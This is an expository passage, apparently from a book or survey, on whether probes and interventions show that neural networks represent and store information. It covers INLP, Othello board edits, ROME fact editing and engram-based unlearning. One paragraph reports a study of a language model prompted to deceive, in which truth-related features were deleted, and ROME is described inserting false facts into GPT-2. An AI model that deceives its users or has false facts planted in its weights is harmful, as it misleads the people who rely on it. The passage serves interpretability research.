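If a probe passes all these controls, the information comes from the trained network, but the network may either store it or only be disposed to produce it. Hewitt's gold box would also pass. Its answers are easy to read from its output but hard to get from the puzzle, a randomly built box would not produce them, and they are right for puzzles nobody has tried before. Yet the box may contain no answers until a puzzle arrives, since it could work out each one then. A box that looked up its answers in a huge table would give the same output and pass the same controls.

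Jordan's sport, unlike the answer to a puzzle, can't be worked out from the input, so the network must have kept something from training that links his name to basketball. But what it kept could be the kind of disposition De Brigard describes, which would give the same results as stored content on all these controls.

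## Does the network use what the probe reads?

Even when a probe's answer comes from what the network learned, later layers might not use the pattern that the probe reads. Researchers test this by changing the activations partway through the computation and letting the remaining layers run. They can remove the information and check whether the output gets worse, or replace it and check whether the output changes to match. Harding and others call a pattern a representation only if the network uses the information it carries.

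### Removing information

The output of a linear probe depends only on how far the activations h extend in the direction of the probe's coefficients w. If w is scaled to length 1, this formula deletes that direction:

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

For example, let h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

Now w·h′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same happens for every input, so the probe gives the same answer every time.

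Deleting one direction often leaves others that a probe can use. Suppose one activation is 1 for every basketball player and −1 for everyone else, and another does the same but is wrong for one athlete in ten. A probe will rely on the first. If that one is deleted, a new probe can still be right 90% of the time by using the second. So researchers train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

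Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to delete grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, then counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any deletion can lower accuracy, so they also tested deleting as many random directions as INLP had removed. With nothing deleted, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions deleted | BERT after deletion | BERT after random deletion |
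|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

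The probes could easily tell where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not harm BERT, while deleting part-of-speech information harmed it a lot. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. The result in the last row is little evidence about grammatical relations in particular, because BERT's vectors have only 768 entries and deleting the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage.

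In this experiment the input included the word BERT had to predict, so the task was mostly copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, BERT predicted it correctly 57.7% of the time. Deleting the starts of phrases reduced this to 56.9% and deleting the ends to 56.2%, slightly larger drops than random deletions caused. Phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers, so BERT may have already used them by the last layer. It is therefore more accurate to say that BERT makes little use of phrase boundaries at the last layer than that it doesn't use them.

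After losing part-of-speech information, BERT made the kind of errors one would expect. Its accuracy at predicting hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

INLP deletes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered it with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below normal. By the data processing inequality, later layers could not have recovered information that was gone, so some of it must have survived in a form a linear probe could not find.

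This makes it risky to conclude anything from a deletion that has no effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to delete one yes-or-no piece of information from a model. Afterwards, probes at layer 24 could still decode it with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Because the deletion had not worked, the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

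### Editing an Othello board

Replacing information can give clearer results, because general damage is unlikely to change the output to exactly what the new information implies. The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

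In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and the network learned to predict the next square. The training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second network, trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so this accuracy didn't come from simply memorising games.

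The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. The activations may reveal only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to compute the board. If so, changing the activations so that the probe reads a different board should not change the network's moves to fit that board.

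To test this, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc. When training a probe, one adjusts the coefficients to fit the activations. Here they kept the coefficients fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported the new colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

L is the probe's loss measured against the edited board, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the step several times. They also had to repeat the edit in later layers, because unedited information still reached those layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back.

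The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 when judged against the edited board. In another 1,000 cases, the edited boards could never occur in a legal game, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. Those positions can't have appeared in its training data, so the network seems to work out moves from whatever board its activations represent.

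Linear probes also succeed if they classify discs by owner instead of colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), linear probes that labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the vector for "mine" to the residual stream at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the vector for "empty", the network averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

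The simpler edit is also stronger evidence, because adding a vector can't compute which moves are legal. The network's later layers must have done that.

The network probably uses more than the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have a shortcut, because a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But edits to the board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. A successful edit therefore shows that a network uses a pattern, but not that it depends on that pattern alone.

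Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later tested other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### When the network does not need what the probe picks out

The directions that predict the board in Othello also control the moves, but in image networks there is a much looser match between what probes pick out and what the network depends on. *Much Easier Said Than Done* examines individual activations, called units, in four image networks. Probes ranked highly selective units, which respond strongly to one category and weakly to others, as the most important, but deleting these units did little harm, and sometimes none. The units that the probes picked out were only weakly related to those whose deletion hurt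 the network. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity was a better guide to its importance. The paper suggests that linear probes work as well as they do because the units they pick out partly overlap with the ones that matter.

One reply is that networks are redundant. If ten units carry the same information, a network can lose any one of them without much harm. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that deleting individual units whose function is easy to read changed a language model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It argues for deleting directions instead, which removes a feature from every unit that carries it. The review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes a similar point about image networks. In the studies it describes, deleting one unit at a time suggested that selectivity doesn't help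 a network, but deleting many units together suggested that it helps a little.

Redundancy explains why deleting a single unit may not matter. It explains less well why *Much Easier Said Than Done* deleted groups of units and still found a poor match with the probes.

A probe can also combine features that the network uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates them with a sparse autoencoder. The model had to answer "True" or "False" under a prompt that told it to deceive. Some of the features that a truth probe relied on also had a large gradient, meaning that a small change in them should strongly affect the model's answer. Deleting 16 of these features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, far more than deleting 16 features that only the probe relied on, or 16 random ones. Accuracy did not improve, so deleting the features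 changed the model's answers without making it honest.

### Did the edit change the right thing?

An edit should change the target property completely and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well different methods do this. They gave BERT sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the nearest noun ("keys"). The researchers checked both with separate validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guided the edits.

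Completeness measures how far the edit achieved its aim. If the aim was to replace "singular" with "plural" and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the aim was to remove the subject's number, the ideal probability is 0.5. A probability of p then scores

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

so p = 0.8 gives a completeness of 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the validation probe's output for the other noun, and is 1 if nothing changes. To get a single score for reliability, Canby and colleagues take the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either of them is low. These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting:

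| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method did well on everything. Stronger edits were generally more complete, but past a certain point they damaged the other property more. AlterRep was the most reliable method in the last three layers, while the non-linear methods were more reliable in the first nine.

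AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of deleting the direction. Canby and colleagues think removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart in language. One can replace "boy" with "boys", but English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. Removal may therefore produce activations that no sentence would produce, and a validation probe may respond to them unpredictably.

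The completeness measure may exaggerate how much information a removal leaves behind. If a validation probe is confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half, it has no useful information, but the removal still gets a low score. A completeness of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the information remains, though it does make a removal with no effect, like that of the phrase boundaries, weaker evidence than a replacement with the expected effect. With most settings, AlterRep's replacement had the expected effect, making BERT choose the wrong form of nearly every verb.

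Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, object that an edit to activations can never guarantee that only one property has changed. They edit the sentence instead. For example, they change the Spanish "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer, masculine) to the feminine "La programadora talentosa" and leave the rest of the sentence the same. Probes that read whole sentences had predicted the noun's gender with more than 90% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to about 60% on data that included these altered sentences, which suggests that they had relied on other clues.

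Editing the sentence gives better control over what changes, but it changes the activations in every layer. The experiment can therefore show that gender affects the output, but not which pattern of activations causes the effect. To test a particular pattern, a researcher still has to edit the activations.

### Edits that open an unused path

An edit can produce exactly the expected output and still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that takes a number x, computes three activations, and outputs x again:

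h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

A probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but the output doesn't depend on h₁. The output would change if h₂ did, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ affects the output in practice.

Now take the input 3, so that h = (3, 0, 3), and try to make the network behave as if the input were 5, for which h = (5, 0, 5). A researcher who doesn't know how the network works might edit the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂. Along v, the two inputs differ by (5 − 3)/√2 = √2. The edit adds this much of v:

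(3, 0, 3) + √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (4, 1, 3).

The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The edit used the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which the network never otherwise uses, so v only appears to carry the input.

The same thing can happen in a real language model. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model normally continues with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction they could edit to make the model behave as if the names had come in the opposite order. Editing the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Yet replacing all the activations in that layer, including that direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

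The researchers deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. If the rest had carried the information, the edit should still have worked, but its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Editing it removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name, and the edit still removed 127.5% after the same kind of deletion.

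Makelov and colleagues concede that the small example is somewhat artificial, because one can choose different axes for the three activations so that v carries the input and h₃ is part of the unused path. They think the distinction is more meaningful in a real transformer, where such a choice would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

They also argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, which makes it less likely that the illusion explains the Othello results. The vectors for "mine" and "yours" also came from probes trained only to predict the board, whereas the misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a search for whatever would change the output.

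### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The illusion in GPT-2 arose from a linear edit. More flexible edits create a bigger problem. Suppose researchers think that a network follows some algorithm with an intermediate value, such as whether two shapes match. They look for a reversible map φ that rewrites the activations so that certain entries hold this value. They then replace those entries with the ones from another input and convert the result back:

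h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with those entries replaced).

If the network's output changes just as the algorithm's would, they conclude that the network follows the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, this test is almost worthless. A suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

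- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough activations, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the inputs, so the map φ, rather than the network, can compute the algorithm's answer and then choose activations that make the network output it.

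The researchers tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using an algorithm with one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough φ, the algorithm agreed perfectly with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, agreement was close to perfect only in a fully trained model. In a smaller network, trained to compare two pairs of inputs, the intermediate values seemed easier to find in early layers with linear maps, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

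Sutter and colleagues accept that their proof relies on "a form of extreme overfitting". The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. But the maps in their experiments did work on examples not used in training, so this limitation only partly weakens their argument.

A better reply is to allow only simple maps. But this assumes that networks encode information simply, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers face the same dilemma with probes, and one of the controls they use there, comparing the trained network with one that has random weights, should help here too. The Othello result is fairly safe from this objection because the edit adds a fixed vector, which can do very little of the network's computation itself.

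### Decoding and steering a story

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues tested decoding and replacement together. They asked four language models with 24 to 32 billion weights to "write a long story", and collected 2,000 stories containing 23,355 main events. Another language model labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters, or in the story's world. Probes then used the activations at the end of one event to predict the labels of later ones.

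In all four models, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than a baseline based on how common each label was. But compared with predictors that saw only the text of the story so far, they were clearly better only on the next event. Much of their success on later events may therefore reflect clues in the story rather than anything special about the activations.

The researchers next tried to steer the models towards or away from social events, which change something between characters. At every step of writing, they added or subtracted the probe's direction for a social event coming next. In OLMo, adding the direction fairly strongly raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it equally strongly lowered the share by 24.4. At double the strength, the share rose by 26.1 points and fell by 32.7, but 7 of the 100 stories written with the direction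 added contained no events.

The same method failed in Gemma, although its probes were the most accurate of the four. At higher strengths, pushing in either direction reduced the share of social events, and much of the text became incoherent. Accurate decoding therefore doesn't guarantee control over the output. Gemma may still use the information, since the researchers may have edited the wrong layer or edited it in the wrong way.

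Even the success in OLMo doesn't show that the model uses this direction when nobody edits its activations. The push that changed the share by 17.1 and 24.4 points was 16 times the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, far beyond their normal range. The edits also affected the other two kinds of event. Jung and colleagues say only that the direction can change what the model writes. The edits in Othello are better evidence of normal use, because each one had a specific set of correct moves and the network got nearly all of them right.

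### What a successful edit leaves open

Suppose researchers replace the pattern for "plays basketball" at the name "Michael Jordan" with the one for "plays tennis", and the model then outputs "tennis". If the edit passes the checks above, this result is a good reply to those who doubt that the model represents the information a probe can decode. The model uses the pattern to produce its output, so the pattern isn't like ripples in a pond.

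The result doesn't help decide between stored content and dispositions. The two views differ on whether the name retrieved the pattern or created it afresh, but the researchers intervene only once the pattern is there, so both views predict that the model will say "tennis".

Experiments with Othello show that an edit can succeed even when the weights never stored the content being edited. The position in the middle of a new game did not exist when the network was trained, so the weights can't contain a record of it. They contain a way to work out a position from a list of moves. Researchers can still edit the position the network has worked out, and the network then predicts moves that are legal in the edited position.

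Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but their claim is about activations, not weights. Editing activations doesn't change the weights, so the next time someone types "Michael Jordan plays", the model will answer "basketball" again, whether its weights contain that fact or only a disposition to produce the pattern. To investigate what lasts between prompts, researchers have to change the weights.

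## Can one item be separated from the rest in the weights?

If the weights store the fact about Michael Jordan as a separate item, something in them should represent that fact and not, say, the fact about Serena Williams. In 1990, three philosophers argued that many networks contain no such separate items. Researchers have since learned to change single facts in trained networks, and one group has proposed a formula for extracting individual memories from the weights.

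### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Suppose Alice goes to her office, wanting both to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be there. In common-sense terms, the second desire alone may have made her go, although the first could have done so by itself. Similarly, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

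Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption behind such explanations "propositional modularity". It says that beliefs and desires are states that

- have a meaning,
- are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and
- cause behaviour and other beliefs, with some active on a particular occasion and others not.

Older computer models of memory store items separately. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own labelled node, so a programmer can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

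For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to tell ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encoded the animal and the other eight the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions it had not seen in training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

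If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has only 68 weights, plus five constants that shift the units' totals. Every answer depends on many of these numbers, each of which contributes to many other answers too. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular computation, because no part of the network represents only that proposition.

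They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. The two networks also had no common feature, describable in terms of weights and units, that could count as the belief that dogs have fur.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks like these turn out to be the best models of human memory, then beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist. They take no position on whether these networks are the best models.

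The comparison between A and B is the weaker part of the argument. Two networks trained separately can differ throughout even when they learn the same propositions, so widespread differences don't show that "Fish have eggs" has no separable place in Network B. A better test is to try to change a single item in one trained network.

### Neither patterns nor dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues consider several objections, two of which match the main views about what probes recover. According to one, the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition. In Network A, this pattern is the four numbers 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own pattern.

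One objection to treating beliefs as activation patterns is that the patterns don't last. A network has a given pattern only while it processes the matching input, but most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. A network also has only one pattern at a time, whereas a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once. If this objection is right, a probe on activations cannot be detecting a lasting belief.

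Ramsey and colleagues credit the other objection to Ned Block and Frank Jackson. It holds that a lasting belief is the disposition to produce the pattern. Chalmers, like Beckmann, places dispositional beliefs in a network's weights. Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate causes. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both. In a network like A, they argue, the disposition behind one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another, so nothing could make it true that one was causally active and the other was not.

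This is also a problem for the dispositional account of memory traces. If all of a network's dispositions depend on the same weights, a single trace may be just a way of describing what the whole network does with one cue.

A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory so that nobody could find the sentence by looking, yet someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a neural network might likewise have a hidden code that keeps its propositions separate, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to their critics to show that such a code is likely.

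### Shared weights with separate effects

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to an earlier step. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the network's representation of a proposition can't play a causal role because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, and they don't argue for that. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if the gene's complicated chemical structure is not a meaningful unit in biochemistry.

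Egan adds that rival theories, on which the mind works with sentence-like symbols, have a similar problem. They can't supply a separate symbol for everything a person believes, so their defenders also treat many lasting beliefs as dispositions.

Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), offer a counterexample to the claim that items encoded in the same connections must all be active together. Egan describes it as a simple network in which one can add or delete a single item even though its encoding is distributed. The counterexample is disputable, because the features that act separately in such a model may not be the ones that are distributed.

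An even simpler case shows what such a counterexample needs. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and computes a score for "plays basketball", where a positive score means yes and a negative score means no. Jordan's name arrives as (1, 1) and Williams's as (1, −1). With the weights (0, 2), the scores are

- Jordan: 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2
- Williams: 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2.

We can split these weights into two parts:

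(0, 2) = (1, 1) + (−1, 1).

The part (1, 1) gives 1 + 1 = 2 for Jordan and 1 − 1 = 0 for Williams. The part (−1, 1) gives 0 for Jordan and −2 for Williams. Both parts use both weights, but each affects the output for only one name. Items can therefore share weights without all being active whenever one is. The earlier Hopfield example, in which subtracting one pattern left the other intact, supports the same conclusion.

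However, (0, 2) is also the sum of (0, 1) and (0, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs. We cannot identify the useful split from the weights alone, because we also need to know which two names the layer will receive. Network A is harder to split than this example because its hidden units apply a non-linear function to their totals.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for individual facts in a language model. Their method for finding them, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

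1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer, then let the model continue.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activations carried information that mattered to the prediction. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLP layers. Restoring their contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

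Causal tracing changes activations and not weights, so to study storage, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They treat the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. The key is the layer's typical activity at the end of the subject's name, averaged over texts that begin with different random words. To find the value, they search for an output that would make the model give the new answer without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be. The new matrix is

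W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C summarizes the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, and including it reduces the change's effect on them. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

In the two-weight layer, suppose we want Jordan's score to be −2 instead of 2. If Jordan and Williams are the only keys, C has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so C⁻¹k is (0.5, 0.5) and Λ is (−2 − 2)/1 = −4. The edit adds (−2, −2), which changes both weights, from (0, 2) to (−2, 0). Jordan's score becomes −2, and Williams's stays at −2.

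ROME comes close to separating one fact from the rest in a real model. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact. Afterwards, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects where the old answer was true, the model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but what it wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same.

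One item changes and its neighbours mostly stay the same, which is roughly what Henry's nap requires. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can change a single item in a distributed network.

### Edits that work in one direction

But the item that changes is narrower than a belief. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits are directional. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. Chalmers describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It will advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it won't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It also handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't seem to find a robust representation of the proposition.

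The dispositional view explains this easily. ROME's key is the activity that the subject's name produces, so the edit changes what the model does when it processes that name. A prompt that begins with "Rome" produces a different key.

A defender of stored content can reply that the fact is stored twice, once for each direction, as Meng and colleagues suggest. An edit may also be poor evidence of what a model learns in training. Training texts mention the Eiffel Tower in many kinds of sentence and can establish links in both directions, while ROME adds a link in only one. The failure on reversed questions shows that the inserted item is tied to its cue, but not that everything learned in training is tied to a cue.

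### The best place to edit

If facts have separate places in the weights, an edit should work best where causal tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, states correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer with ROME worked. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

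At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them. ROME's average score was above 96% at all nine layers tested except the last.

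Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods, because location might matter more for deleting a fact than for replacing it. Across all these tests, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Their tentative explanation is that an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so one layer can add enough in favour of "Paris" to outweigh what several others add for "Seattle". They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

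A successful edit is thus weaker evidence of separate storage than it first appears. It shows that researchers can add an item with a specific effect, but not that they found or removed the original.

Later work on editing has the same limitation. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's changes to work out which layer was edited and what kind of relation the edit concerned. An inserted fact can therefore be distinct and detectable in the weights, but only because an editor added it in one piece. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time for many facts together, and need not leave a distinct change for each fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing to moral judgments, edits a default layer without using causal tracing.

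### A formula for a memory trace

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, try to extract what training left behind. "Engram" is neuroscientists' word for a memory trace, and the paper borrows four criteria from their search for traces in brains. For a network that sorts pictures, the engram for cats should meet these conditions:

- **Specificity:** it has no effect on pictures of other things.
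- **Reactivation:** it reproduces the network's internal activity for cats.
- **Sufficiency:** adding it to a network that has not learned about cats makes that network recognise them.
- **Necessity:** removing it from the trained network takes that ability away.

The researchers choose a set of target inputs, such as pictures of cats, and a set of reference inputs, such as pictures of everything else. X⁺ and X⁻ are the activations that reach a given layer for each set. If training changed the layer's weights by ΔW, the engram W⁺ should do what ΔW does for the target inputs and nothing for the reference inputs. Apart from a constant factor, the quantity to minimise is

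‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖².

Let S⁺ be X⁺ multiplied by its own transpose, which records how strongly each pair of incoming activations occurs together in the target set, and let S⁻ be the same for the reference set. Setting the derivative to zero gives W⁺(S⁺ + S⁻) = ΔW S⁺. Kwon and colleagues then treat the random weights at the start of training as if they were zero, so that ΔW is simply the trained matrix W. The result is

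W⁺ = W S⁺(S⁺ + S⁻)^†.

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which serves as matrix division and exists even for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. Using the formula takes one pass of the data through the network and no further training.

In the two-weight layer, take Jordan's name as the target and Williams's as the reference. S⁺ has 1 in all four places. S⁻ has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so their sum has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The formula gives

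W⁺ = (0, 2)S⁺ / 2 = (2, 2) / 2 = (1, 1).

This is the same part that we separated by hand. Removing it leaves (−1, 1), which gives 0 for Jordan and −2 for Williams.

### What happens when researchers remove an engram

Kwon and colleagues removed single classes from networks that sort pictures, then compared each result with a network retrained without that class. Their score multiplies how closely the two networks' accuracies match on the deleted class, on the remaining classes and on test pictures, so a perfect match scores 1. With ten classes, removing the engram scored 0.930, or 0.984 after they tuned the removal's strength. The best of the other methods scored 0.956, and retrained networks scored 0.999 when compared with one another.

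In a network with 100 classes, deleting one class lowered accuracy on related classes (as maple trees are to oaks) by 0.80 percentage points on average and had almost no effect on unrelated ones. The loss grew smoothly with the similarity of the inputs. So the items overlap, but researchers can still largely separate them.

They also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model trained further on a benchmark of made-up facts, by removing a tenth of those facts. The model then scored 0.028 for word-for-word recall, where 1 means no forgetting and 0 means recall as poor as that of a model that never saw the facts. The method's overall score was 0.818, compared with 0.955 for the best of the slower methods that retrain the model. One reason is its privacy score of 0.645, which means that someone who examined the model's outputs could still sometimes detect that it had trained on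 the deleted facts.

Most of these experiments test necessity, since they remove an engram or vary its strength in a trained network. The direct test of sufficiency would add the engram for cats to an untrained network and check whether the network then recognises cats. Kwon and colleagues define sufficiency this way but do not report such an experiment.

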